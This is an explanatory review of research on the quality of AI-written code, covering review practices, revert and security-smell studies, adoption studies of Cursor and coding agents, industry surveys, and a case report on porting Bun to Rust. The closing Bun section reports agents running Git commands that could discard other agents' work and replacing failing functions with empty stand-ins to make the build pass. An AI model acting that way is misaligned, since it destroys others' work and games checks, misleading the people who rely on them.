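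Despite this pressure on reviewers, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human ones. However, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had run the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Whether agents' work now gets less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

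One reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI can do much of the reviewing. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest evidence, a randomised experiment at the Indian health company TATA 1mg that tested the company's own AI reviewer with more than 200 engineers. Reviews took significantly less time with the tool, and *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) puts the reduction at 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. But reviewers also finish sooner if they read less carefully, and these figures don't show how many faults got through.

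Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that AI review alone is not enough. At that company, 82% of developers had used AI to review code and 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they were reviewing, yet most still found it harder to keep up. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The backlog might be longer without AI review.

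Organisations disagree about whether people should review code. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review it, while the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require a human reviewer for every change. Most of the developers in Newman and colleagues' interviews wanted something in between, with AI removing small errors so that people could concentrate on design and intent. Among the strategies they ranked that did not depend on AI, developers most often chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them. The next most common choice was giving reviewers more context on what the author intended, which also moves work back to the person who ran the agent.

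Reviewers also worry about how AI affects their own attention. In the survey, 46% said that after relying on AI, they feared at least half the time that their review was insufficient. Developers suggested remedies for the other main problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for this one.

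## AI and human pull requests in public projects

Public projects on GitHub keep a record of every pull request, later edit and reverted change, so researchers can track AI code after review. They first have to identify which code an AI wrote, which is difficult.

### How researchers identify AI code

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin) had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. Most researchers who use the dataset work with a smaller part that has fuller records, covering 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. Stars are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

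Agents often leave traces of their work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists the traces AIDev relies on: the agent's own account, a label on the pull request, or a note in the commit data. Agents also tend to name their branches (working copies of the code) in a fixed pattern, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identifies Codex's work by the branch prefix "codex/".

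These traces are fairly reliable where they exist. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev credits to agents. The agent had made substantive code changes in 88.9% of them, though about a quarter of those were mixed cases. A person had written the code in 6.2% of the 325.

The human label is less reliable. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) drew its comparison group from other pull requests in the same popular projects, leaving out the known agents' work. An ordinary pull request containing a function pasted from ChatGPT therefore counts as human. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to. So "human" in these studies means only that nobody found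 a trace of AI, and some of the code is not strictly hand-written.

Undisclosed AI code in the "human" group usually makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI changes average 10 faults each and hand-written changes average 6. If 30% of the "human" changes contain AI code and also average 10 faults, the average for the "human" group is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2, and the ratio of AI to "human" faults falls from 1.67 to 1.39.

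Other researchers look for developers who say that they used AI. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for code comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", then used fixed rules and a language model to discard irrelevant comments. In spot checks, 88 of 100 files that the rules accepted and 85 of 100 that the model accepted were AI code. This method finds code from chat tools that AIDev misses, but only when developers leave such comments. Accepted line completions usually leave no trace.

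### Five agents followed for 90 days

Kraishan's study, published in September 2026, is the largest comparison of agents and people on AIDev. It covers 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, with 33,596 from the five agents and 4,027 from people. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days and counted the reverts.

| Who opened the pull request | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines per pull request |
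|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 52 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people in how often their changes were reverted. Codex's changes were less likely to be reverted than people's, and Devin's were more likely, with odds 1.31 times the human odds (interval 1.11 to 1.54). The sample of Claude Code changes is too small to show whether they differ from people's, since the data are compatible with odds 40% lower or 36% higher. Codex opened 65% of the agents' pull requests, so the results for agents as a group mostly reflect Codex.

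Kraishan searched only the 8,933 pull requests with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript for suspected security weaknesses, which the paper calls security smells. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. People were more likely to write a password or key into the code (2.2% against 0.9%) and to use commands that run text as code (0.8% against 0.2%). The human figures come from 1,225 pull requests, so 4.6% is about 56 pull requests and 0.8% is about ten.

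Claude Code was the exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests, or about 23 of 241. But its changes were by far the largest, which gave smells more places to appear. If every line carried the same risk as in a 52-line human change, a 495-line change would contain a smell about 36% of the time (1 − 0.954^9.5). This estimate is rough because smells cluster and sizes vary widely around the medians used here, but it suggests that Claude Code's code may have been no riskier per line than people's.

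Kraishan's comparison of smells per line is inconclusive because more than 90% of the changes in every group contain no smell, so the statistical test mostly compares how many changes have any smell at all. The resulting effect sizes, −0.02 for Codex and +0.05 for Claude Code, are almost exactly the differences between the raw percentages. Kraishan's separate check by size is more useful. Agents had fewer smells per line than people only among the largest changes, and there was no difference in the four smaller size groups.

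### Who gives the agent which task

Nobody assigned tasks to agents and people at random, which Kraishan names as a threat to the results. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) breaks down the same 33,596 agent pull requests by type of work. About 46% of Codex's pull requests were features and 20% were bug fixes, while Copilot's were 33% features and 40% bug fixes. The two agents' revert rates could differ because fixing bugs is different work from adding features. The categories are approximate, since a language model assigned them.

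The agents also get their tasks in different ways. Copilot usually starts from an issue assigned by a project's maintainers, so someone who knows the code has already decided that the task is suitable. Devin can explore the code and choose tasks through a chat or web interface. As with merge rates, an agent looks better if its users discard bad results before opening a pull request, which could explain part of Codex's lead.

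The human and agent pull requests also come from different sets of projects. Kraishan's human pull requests come from 810 projects, all of which also received agent pull requests. But the agents' revert rates cover all 2,807 projects, and 71% of the agents' pull requests come from projects with no human sample. Kraishan also limited how many human pull requests any one project could contribute, but kept all of the agents'. If a few quiet projects merged many Codex changes, Codex's revert rate would be low partly because nobody was working on the files. A fairer comparison would use revert rates for only the 9,750 agent pull requests in Kraishan's sample that come from the 810 shared projects.

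The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because they are calculated as if pull requests were independent, while those in one project share the same reviewers, tests and habits. After a correction for this, the interval for Codex's odds ratio of 0.50 would probably still exclude 1, but the interval for Devin's 1.31 might not.

### Why CodeRabbit found the opposite

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (December 2025) is much less favorable to AI code. It reported 10.83 issues per AI pull request, about 1.7 times the 6.45 per human one. The company counted the issues with its own review system. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI code needs more review.

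| | Kraishan | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 33,596 agent and 4,027 human pull requests | 320 pull requests with signs of AI, 150 without |
| Problems counted | Eight security patterns; reverts within 90 days | Issues of any kind, including naming and formatting |
| Result | Share of pull requests with at least one | Average number per pull request |

The samples also differ in what they count as AI work. Kraishan's AI group is work by five named agents, mostly Codex. CodeRabbit's is changes with some sign that an AI was a co-author, which could include work by a developer who used a chat assistant for part of it. CodeRabbit says it can't guarantee that its human group is purely human. Any AI-assisted code in that group would make the true gap larger than the reported one, as in the invented example above.

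The two results probably differ mostly because they count different problems. The biggest gap in CodeRabbit's data is in readability, where AI changes had more than three times as many issues as human ones. Kraishan's security patterns can't detect an unclear name, and few people would revert a working change because of one. The two also count different security problems. CodeRabbit reports up to 2.74 times as many security issues in AI changes, especially mishandled passwords and insecure object references, which let one user open another's records by changing an identifier. Kraishan's text search can find a password written into the code but not a missing permission check.

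CodeRabbit reports an average, which a few very bad changes can raise a lot. If nine changes have 5 issues each and a tenth has 60, the average is 10.5, though a typical change has 5. In a count like Kraishan's, the tenth change would be just one more pull request with a problem. CodeRabbit found many more such outliers among the AI changes. It also counts issues per pull request, not per line, so if its AI changes were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, the rate per line would be the same.

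According to IT Brief UK, CodeRabbit tested the difference with Poisson rate ratios, a method that assumes issues turn up independently at a steady rate. The outliers contradict that assumption, so the real uncertainty is larger than the reported intervals. Still, a rate ratio of 1.7 is not small, and it fits METR's finding that maintainers rejected many agent changes for poor quality even though the tests passed. In 2025, AI changes may have drawn more complaints from a reviewer even if people undid them no more often than other changes.

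### After the merge

Reverts are rare, and developers repair most bad code instead. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 files created by people in the same 100 projects. They collected every later change to these files up to the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history.

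| | Agent-created files | Human-created files |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Bug fixes | 181 (12%) | 284 (17%) |
| New features | 336 (22%) | 256 (15%) |
| Changes made by people | 83% | 93% |

Agent files needed about a third fewer bug fixes than human files. They also had about half as many changes in the first month, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month and was only 9% over the whole period. As with low churn, fewer changes don't prove that the code was better, and Sawada and colleagues say so. The human sample may also contain more documents, since documentation changes made up 16% of the changes to human files and 11% of those to agent files.

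They had to leave out Codex, which had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data, because its name doesn't appear on its commits and they couldn't tell its work from its user's. The 83% in the last row has a similar problem, since a repair made with an AI assistant counts as human work if the developer commits it under their own name.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Rahman et al., 2026) tracks whether merged pull requests needed a verified bug fix to the same file within 30 days. In a comparison within 218 projects, agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing one compared with human pull requests. The agent that made the original change also made 69.6% of the fixes. Verified fixes are better evidence of whether code was right when it was merged than a count of all later changes, because someone confirmed that the later work was a repair. However, agent changes tend to be longer, and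 longer changes have more to repair.

Another way to measure the same thing is how long code stays untouched, but published results contradict each other. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues took 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev projects and analysed them in 88 ways that researchers could reasonably have chosen.

The comparison depends heavily on whether it includes vendored code (copies of other people's software) and code that a program had generated. Together these made up about a third of the human lines, and when a project updates a vendored copy, it replaces every line at once. By the end of 2025, people had changed or deleted 50.3% of the human lines with those files included and 30.1% without them. The figure for agent lines was about 23% either way.

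Lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise, lasted longer than human lines, and the direction of this result hardly ever changed. In the team's earlier analysis of the same lines, the hazard ratio was 0.76, meaning that at any moment after the merge, a supervised agent's line was about 24% less likely to change than a human line in the same project. Most of the supervised agents' code came from Copilot.

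The result for Devin depended on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. When they treated every line as independent, they found that Devin's lines changed sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But a single commit can rewrite a thousand lines, and those changes are not independent. When the researchers grouped lines by project, they found a difference in only 3 of the 22 analyses, no more than after shuffling the labels at random. They found no difference in any analysis within projects.

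The reason for a change is harder to establish than its date. In the earlier analysis, Rahman and Shihab sorted changes by keywords in their descriptions. One keyword, "auth", also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commit messages. Before they corrected this, 29.7% of changes to agent code and 18.8% of changes to human code were classed as preventive. The difficulty of classifying changes also affects a study by Xia and Miller, which followed 182 projects until May 2026. It found that agent lines changed about as often as human lines but got more bug fixes (hazard ratio 1.49). Rahman and colleagues found that the bug-fix result depends on how bug fixes are identified.

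### AI code across GitHub

AIDev covers agents in fairly popular projects. Mao and colleagues looked more widely, at 19,816 files whose comments credit an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. They matched these files with 36,467 human-written ones from the same projects, in the same language and of similar length where possible, and ran static analysis on both sets.

| | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
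| Warnings of all kinds per 1,000 lines | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| High-risk security warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Critical security warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Duplicated lines | 18.7% | 25.9% |

The doubling of high-risk warnings is the most worrying figure, but the gap between AI and human files varies greatly by language. In JavaScript the rate was 4.02 for AI files and 1.14 for human files. In Python it was 0.55 for AI files and 0.45 for human files. In TypeScript, which is closely related to JavaScript, AI files had about a tenth as many warnings as human files. Because the difference reverses between two such similar languages, it probably reflects the kinds of project more than the use of AI.

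Mao and colleagues also report that developers edited about 2% of the AI files within 90 days, against 0.3% of the human files. This comparison is hard to trust because the human files came from commits that changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI files. Commits of that size are often bulk imports of finished code, which nobody needs to edit soon afterwards. Such imports would also raise the share of duplicated lines. Both edit rates are also far below the roughly three later changes per file that Sawada and colleagues counted, so many of these files may be in projects that nobody is working on.

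Liu and colleagues ran static analysis on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits with explicit traces of five AI tools, across 6,299 projects. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and 89.3% of all the issues were code smells. The commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed. The study did not include a human comparison group because Liu and colleagues didn't think they could build a reliable one.

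Of the tracked issues, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. A manual check of 99 issues suggests that about 14% were false alarms. Without a comparable figure for human-written code, nobody can tell whether 22.7% is high. The other 77.3% includes issues that disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the file for another reason.

### Eighty-seven kinds of mistake

Warning counts don't show what developers have to repair. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (November 2026), Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues catalogued 87 kinds of issue from three sources. They inspected 914 commits whose messages seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and confirmed 230. They read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations, chosen because the model had apologised, and found 453 exchanges about a real mistake. They also interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

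In 39% of the cases, the code does the wrong thing, and in about a quarter, it doesn't build or refers to something that doesn't exist. Maintainability problems make up 12%. In one commit, Copilot correctly updated a project to a new version of OpenSSL, a security library, but invented the checksum, the number used to check that a download is genuine, so the project would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it. In a conversation, a developer complained that the model had written a component the project already had. An architectural review should catch this kind of duplication.

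The conversations and the commits contained different mistakes. A fundamentally wrong approach appeared 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose approach has visibly failed. Studies of merged code miss these failures and the time developers spent on them.

The researchers could identify a cause for 186 issues. They attributed 116 to the model, for example because it lost track of a long conversation or did not follow an instruction. They attributed the other 70 to the request, and in 43 of those the developer had left out part of the requirements. This is some evidence that written specifications help.

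The catalogue doesn't show how common these mistakes are, or whether people make them less often, because Tufano and colleagues looked only for AI mistakes that somebody had mentioned. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought that many of the mistakes resembled human ones.

### An ordinary process

The merged changes in these studies had usually passed some check, because somebody had to accept them and many projects run automatic tests first, but the check was often light. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in public projects in mid-2025 had no human review. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's, which averaged 3.6 human reviews each. The researchers did not record whether anyone had written a specification or reviewed the design.

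The results therefore describe AI code under the ordinary processes of 2025, which ranged from careful review to the person who had run the agent merging its code with a single click. In these results, merged agent code was not clearly worse than the human code around it, except that it may have needed more early fixes. A disciplined process could improve on that, but these data can't show by how much, because nobody sorted the projects by process.

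That ordinary process has since come under more pressure. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes reviewing for Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and the monthly number of first-time contributors more than tripled between June and October. One account opened twelve pull requests in under three hours. Lamb had always tried to review each contributor's work carefully, believing that anyone who had put in the effort deserved it, but could no longer keep that up. Much of the AI code Lamb sees is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Such a change would pass its tests and raise no static analysis warnings, and every study of merged code would count it as a success unless someone later removed it.

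## Projects before and after adopting AI tools

A comparison of AI and human pull requests misses any effect that AI tools have on the rest of a project. A team with an agent may merge more code, review it less carefully or stop tidying old files, which affects its hand-written code too. Researchers can capture these effects, without knowing who wrote which line, by following whole projects before and after they adopt a tool. They then have to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

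### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose some projects adopt an AI editor in January and similar projects don't. A static analyser counts the average number of warnings per project in the months before and after January.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt the editor | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Similar projects that don't | 180 | 240 | +60 |

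Projects usually gain warnings as they grow, so the tool can't account for all 100 warnings that the adopters gained. If they would have gained 60 anyway, as the other projects did, the tool added 100 − 60 = 40. Comparing the groups only after adoption would give 300 − 240 = 60, which wrongly includes the difference of 20 warnings that existed before adoption.

When projects differ greatly in size, researchers usually compare growth rates. The adopters' warnings grew by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.33, so the adopters ended up with 12.5% more warnings than if theirs had grown at the others' rate (1.5 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1.125).

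Both calculations assume that without the tool, the two groups would have changed in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to. For example, if a team adopts an AI editor because it is about to build a mobile app, the app would add new warnings even if people wrote it by hand, but they would all be counted as effects of the editor.

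### The projects that adopted Cursor

The most detailed study of this kind, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It compares 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but were in the same programming languages and had similar histories of activity. The monthly data run to August 2025. Most of the adopters were small, with a median of three contributors.

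Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, the researchers couldn't use a single before-and-after date. They fitted a statistical model to the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopting project would have developed without it, and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome.

In the first month after adoption, the number of lines added rose three- to fivefold, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30.3% on average and complexity by 41.6%, both measured with SonarQube, and both stayed high for the six months shown. The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which doesn't match its results. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

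Most of the warnings were about tidiness. In a sample of only the adopting projects, new naming warnings rose from about 12 to 33 per project per month, the largest increase of any category. New security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8 and logic errors from 7.6 to 9.7. These are before-and-after counts, so part of each increase would probably have happened without the tools.

### More code or worse code?

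Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so both would double if a project doubled in size and its quality stayed the same. A second model therefore compared projects month by month, controlling for size, output and the previous month's warnings or complexity. In this model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher.

If that is right, much of the damage comes from having more code, not from worse code per line. The increase may not be damage if the extra code does something useful, though someone still has to maintain it. The study did not measure the features that the projects gained.

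There are three reasons to be careful with this interpretation. The 9% is an effect on top of the previous month's complexity, so it could build up to more over time. He and colleagues also list lines of code among the controls in their first analysis, so project size alone can't explain why the estimate falls from 41.6% to 9%. And two other versions of difference-in-differences, which they report in an appendix, give different results:

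| Change after adopting Cursor | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Commits | +3%* | +18% | −1%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4%* |

\* Not statistically significant

Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can be biased when projects adopt at different times, because it sometimes uses earlier adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method avoids this and shows no increase in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues suggest that it may have too little data to detect an increase, since it analyses each month's adopters separately. But its 95% intervals run from about −30% to +14% for warnings and from −23% to +20% for complexity, so they exclude the main estimates.

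Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also adjusts only for projects' characteristics before adoption, so if Cursor raised the number of warnings simply by adding code, its estimate should include the whole increase. The finding that Cursor speeds up output at first is therefore much more secure than the finding that it harms quality.

The researchers' estimates also imply that a 42% rise in complexity would cut the number of lines added in the next month by about 22%. But complexity would have to reach more than four times its original level to cancel the gain from Cursor, so technical debt can't explain why the gain disappeared so quickly. The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it.

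### When does a project adopt AI?

The results depend on when each project adopted Cursor. Nobody recorded those dates, so He et al. used the date of the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file, such as `.cursorrules`, which holds a project's standing instructions to the AI. This gives an exact date for hundreds of projects, but people may have started using Cursor on a different date.

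A developer might use Cursor for weeks before writing a configuration file, in which case some of its effect falls in the "before" period and the estimate is too small. The file also doesn't show whether anyone else on the project used Cursor, or for how long. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis for projects where the people who edited the configuration files had also made at least 80% of the commits. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger there, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

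Some of the comparison projects may have used Cursor without saving a configuration file, and others probably used other AI tools. Among the adopters, 382 had traces of another tool, usually Copilot. The study therefore compares Cursor adopters with projects that had the usual mix of hand-written and AI-assisted code in 2024 and 2025.

A team might also write the instructions just as it starts a major piece of work. Some of the jump in the first month could then come from the new work, and checks on earlier trends wouldn't reveal this.

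The configuration file is also a small step towards a disciplined process, since someone has written down how the AI should behave. The adopters' code may have become more complex anyway, which is a reason not to expect much from instructions alone. But the study didn't examine what the files contained, and it had no group that used Cursor without them.

### Projects that adopted coding agents

The same research group then studied coding agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026). The study dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent, which is better evidence of use than a configuration file because the agent had certainly written some code by then. Most projects adopted agents in mid-2025, and the data run to November 2025.

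They separated projects with no trace of an AI editor from those that already used one:

| Change after the first agent pull request | No AI editor (401 projects) | AI editor already in use (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +77% | −6%* |
| Commits | +36% | +3%* |
| Warnings | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

\* Not statistically significant

Agents increased output for at least six months in projects that had no AI editor. In projects that already had one, output rose briefly and then fell, and by the sixth month these projects were adding about 61% fewer lines than predicted. The paper's headline figures of 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity are averages of the two groups.

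Extra code can't easily explain the rise in complexity among projects with AI editors, because they weren't adding more. Agents may write more complex code, but something else must have started the rise, perhaps the AI editors, because complexity was already higher than predicted two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu call these earlier trends concerning. This group also had only 73 comparison projects.

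The selection of projects may also have inflated the gains in output. Each adopting project had to have at least ten agent pull requests, so a team that tried an agent twice and then abandoned its project isn't in the sample. The comparison projects didn't have to meet a similar condition, so some of them could have become inactive. This difference would make agents look better on speed and, if busier projects gain complexity faster, worse on quality.

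### Defects at a Chinese carmaker

*The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to the internal development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. After adoption, defect density didn't fall significantly, but defects were more severe.

Developers' use of the assistant's chat was associated with more defects relative to the amount of code, and with more severe ones. Their use of its code completion was associated with fewer defects, but these were also more severe.

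The higher average severity of defects with code completion doesn't necessarily mean a larger number of serious defects. If a hypothetical team had eight minor defects and two serious ones, and completion prevented four of the minor ones, serious defects would rise from 20% to 33% of the total. The average defect would be more severe, but the team would still have two serious ones. This can't explain the results for chat, where the number of defects also rose. But developers probably use chat for harder problems, which would produce more defects and worse ones with or without AI.

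This study tested ordinary use of an assistant at one company. It doesn't show whether specifications or reviews would have prevented the serious defects.

### GitClear's trends

The most widely quoted evidence that AI harms codebases comes from GitClear, which sells code analytics. Its 2026 report, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) lists the main findings:

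- Duplicated blocks of five or more lines rose by 81%.
- Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign that developers are reorganising and reusing code, fell by 70%.
- Changes to code that nobody had touched for more than a year fell by 74%.
- Code that hides errors instead of dealing with them rose by 47%.

These are trends over time with no comparison group, so they combine any effect of AI with the effects of any changes in GitClear's customers, the kinds of software they build or the time companies allow for maintenance. For example, a shift towards younger projects would reduce changes to old code because there would be less of it.

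According to LeadDev, AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits. If they contained no moved code and the other commits hadn't changed, moved code would have fallen by about 25%, but it fell by 70%. AI-assisted commits may be larger than average, and developers may have used AI in many other commits without leaving a trace. But unless AI was involved in most of the code, something else must have reduced moved code too.

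The decline also started early. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises an earlier report in which moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021, before ChatGPT, to less than 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%.

If the rate of duplication in other commits hadn't changed, the quarter of commits that were AI-assisted would need about 4.2 times the old rate to account for the whole 81% rise (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81).

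The finding on error masking best matches other research. In CodeThread, changes to input checks or error handling were among the few features of agent code that seemed to make the next agent fail. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that AI strongly tends to write code "that won't be labeled as a defect". He was also encouraged that duplication was growing more slowly.

GitClear also compared developers who use AI heavily with those who don't use it, and reported in January 2026 that heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code and 9 times as much churn. If both figures are right, heavy users had between 0.9 and 2.25 times as much churn per unit of durable code, so their higher churn may mostly reflect how much more they write. Harding (2026) gives several reasons unrelated to AI why the groups may differ, including that senior engineers and startup teams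 often adopt AI first.

### What the DORA surveys found

DORA, the research programme on software delivery, belongs to Google Cloud, and Google sells coding assistants. DORA surveys people in software teams each year about how much they use AI and how well their team delivers software. One measure of delivery is stability, which falls when releases fail or need urgent repairs.

*AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?* (Mackay, 2026), an article sponsored by a software-quality firm, reports that in 2024 a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 respondents in June and July 2025, reports that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

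The two surveys don't show whether the stability problem has shrunk. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 report measured effects in standard deviations, so its numbers can't be compared with the 7.2% figure.

According to RedMonk (2025), people who used AI more also reported higher code quality in the 2025 survey. They could be right about both quality and stability if each change was slightly better but teams released more changes, or larger ones. They could also be wrong about quality, since METR found that experienced developers misjudged even whether AI had made them faster. DORA compares different people at one time and adjusts for differences in their circumstances, which gives weaker evidence about cause than following the same teams before and after they adopt a tool.

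DORA's 2026 guide to estimating the financial return on AI, *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development*, builds on the 2025 survey rather than a new one. DORA expects most organisations to go through a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability before they benefit. It also warns that generating more code without proper oversight can lead to more checking work and long-term technical debt. The temporary dip is a forecast, and it doesn't match the Cursor projects, where output rose at first and then returned to normal.

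### Do good practices protect a team?

DORA concluded in 2025 that AI amplifies what a team already is. If so, a team's practices should change what it gets out of AI. Google Cloud (2025) says the greatest return comes from good internal platforms (shared tools for building and releasing software), clear workflows and well-aligned teams.

*AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarises the practices that changed the effect of AI in the 2025 survey. Teams that worked in small batches had less friction and better product performance. A clear policy on which AI tools are allowed was associated with less friction and more effective developers. AI adoption was associated with better performance where there was a strong focus on users' needs, and with worse performance where there was not. Sev also presents small batches and version control as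 protection against instability, but the benefits listed for small batches are less friction and better product performance, not greater stability.

Few of these practices belong to the disciplined process that researchers on coding agents describe. Working in small batches comes closest, because small changes are easier to review and undo. The survey supports the general idea that how a team works matters, but it offers little evidence for written specifications or architectural review, which the summary doesn't mention.

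Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), however, found that organisations with strong engineering practices before adopting AI had the same decline in quality as those without. Like DORA, Faros has a commercial interest, since companies worried about quality may buy its tracking software.

The two findings can both be true. Good practices may help a team turn AI's extra output into better results without preventing the decline in quality. A careful team's code can also stay better than other teams' while declining just as fast. In an invented example, serious faults rise by half on every team. A careful team that had four a month now has six, and a less careful team that had eight now has twelve. The careful team's code is still better, but its old process no longer produces the quality it did before AI.

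More recent data suggest that teams have started to adjust. CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests each change. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in its newsletter, describes data from more than 22 million runs in August 2026. The success rate on projects' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were running more checks per change and repairing failures faster. Most teams were still not delivering software faster, and the number of unfinished changes had grown. The extra checks may have helped, but AI models also improved during those months, and CircleCI's data don't separate the two effects.

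## Case reports of large AI-written projects

Since those studies of whole projects, engineers have published accounts of much larger jobs that agents did in 2026 under elaborate checks. Most of these accounts are by people who worked on the projects, so the most useful parts are the details of the checks and the faults that got past them.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory manually. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) attributes many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks to code that released memory too early, twice or never. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after its release.

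Companies have usually avoided rewriting large programs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to port Bun's 535,496 lines. Claude did it between 3 and 14 May 2026. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works there and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so the account also promotes an Anthropic product.)

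Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept the structure of the Zig code, so that people who knew the old code could find their way around the new. The work had four stages:

1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded that too.
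2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For every file, one agent wrote the Rust code and two others, who couldn't see its reasoning, looked for mistakes. Another agent made the corrections.
3. The translated code didn't compile, so agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, with the same kind of review.
4. Agents repaired the code until Bun's existing tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

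Up to 64 agents worked at once, and at first they interfered with each other. About two minutes into the full translation, some were running Git commands that could set aside or discard other agents' unsaved work, so Sumner banned every Git command except committing a specific file. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both practices stopped within hours.

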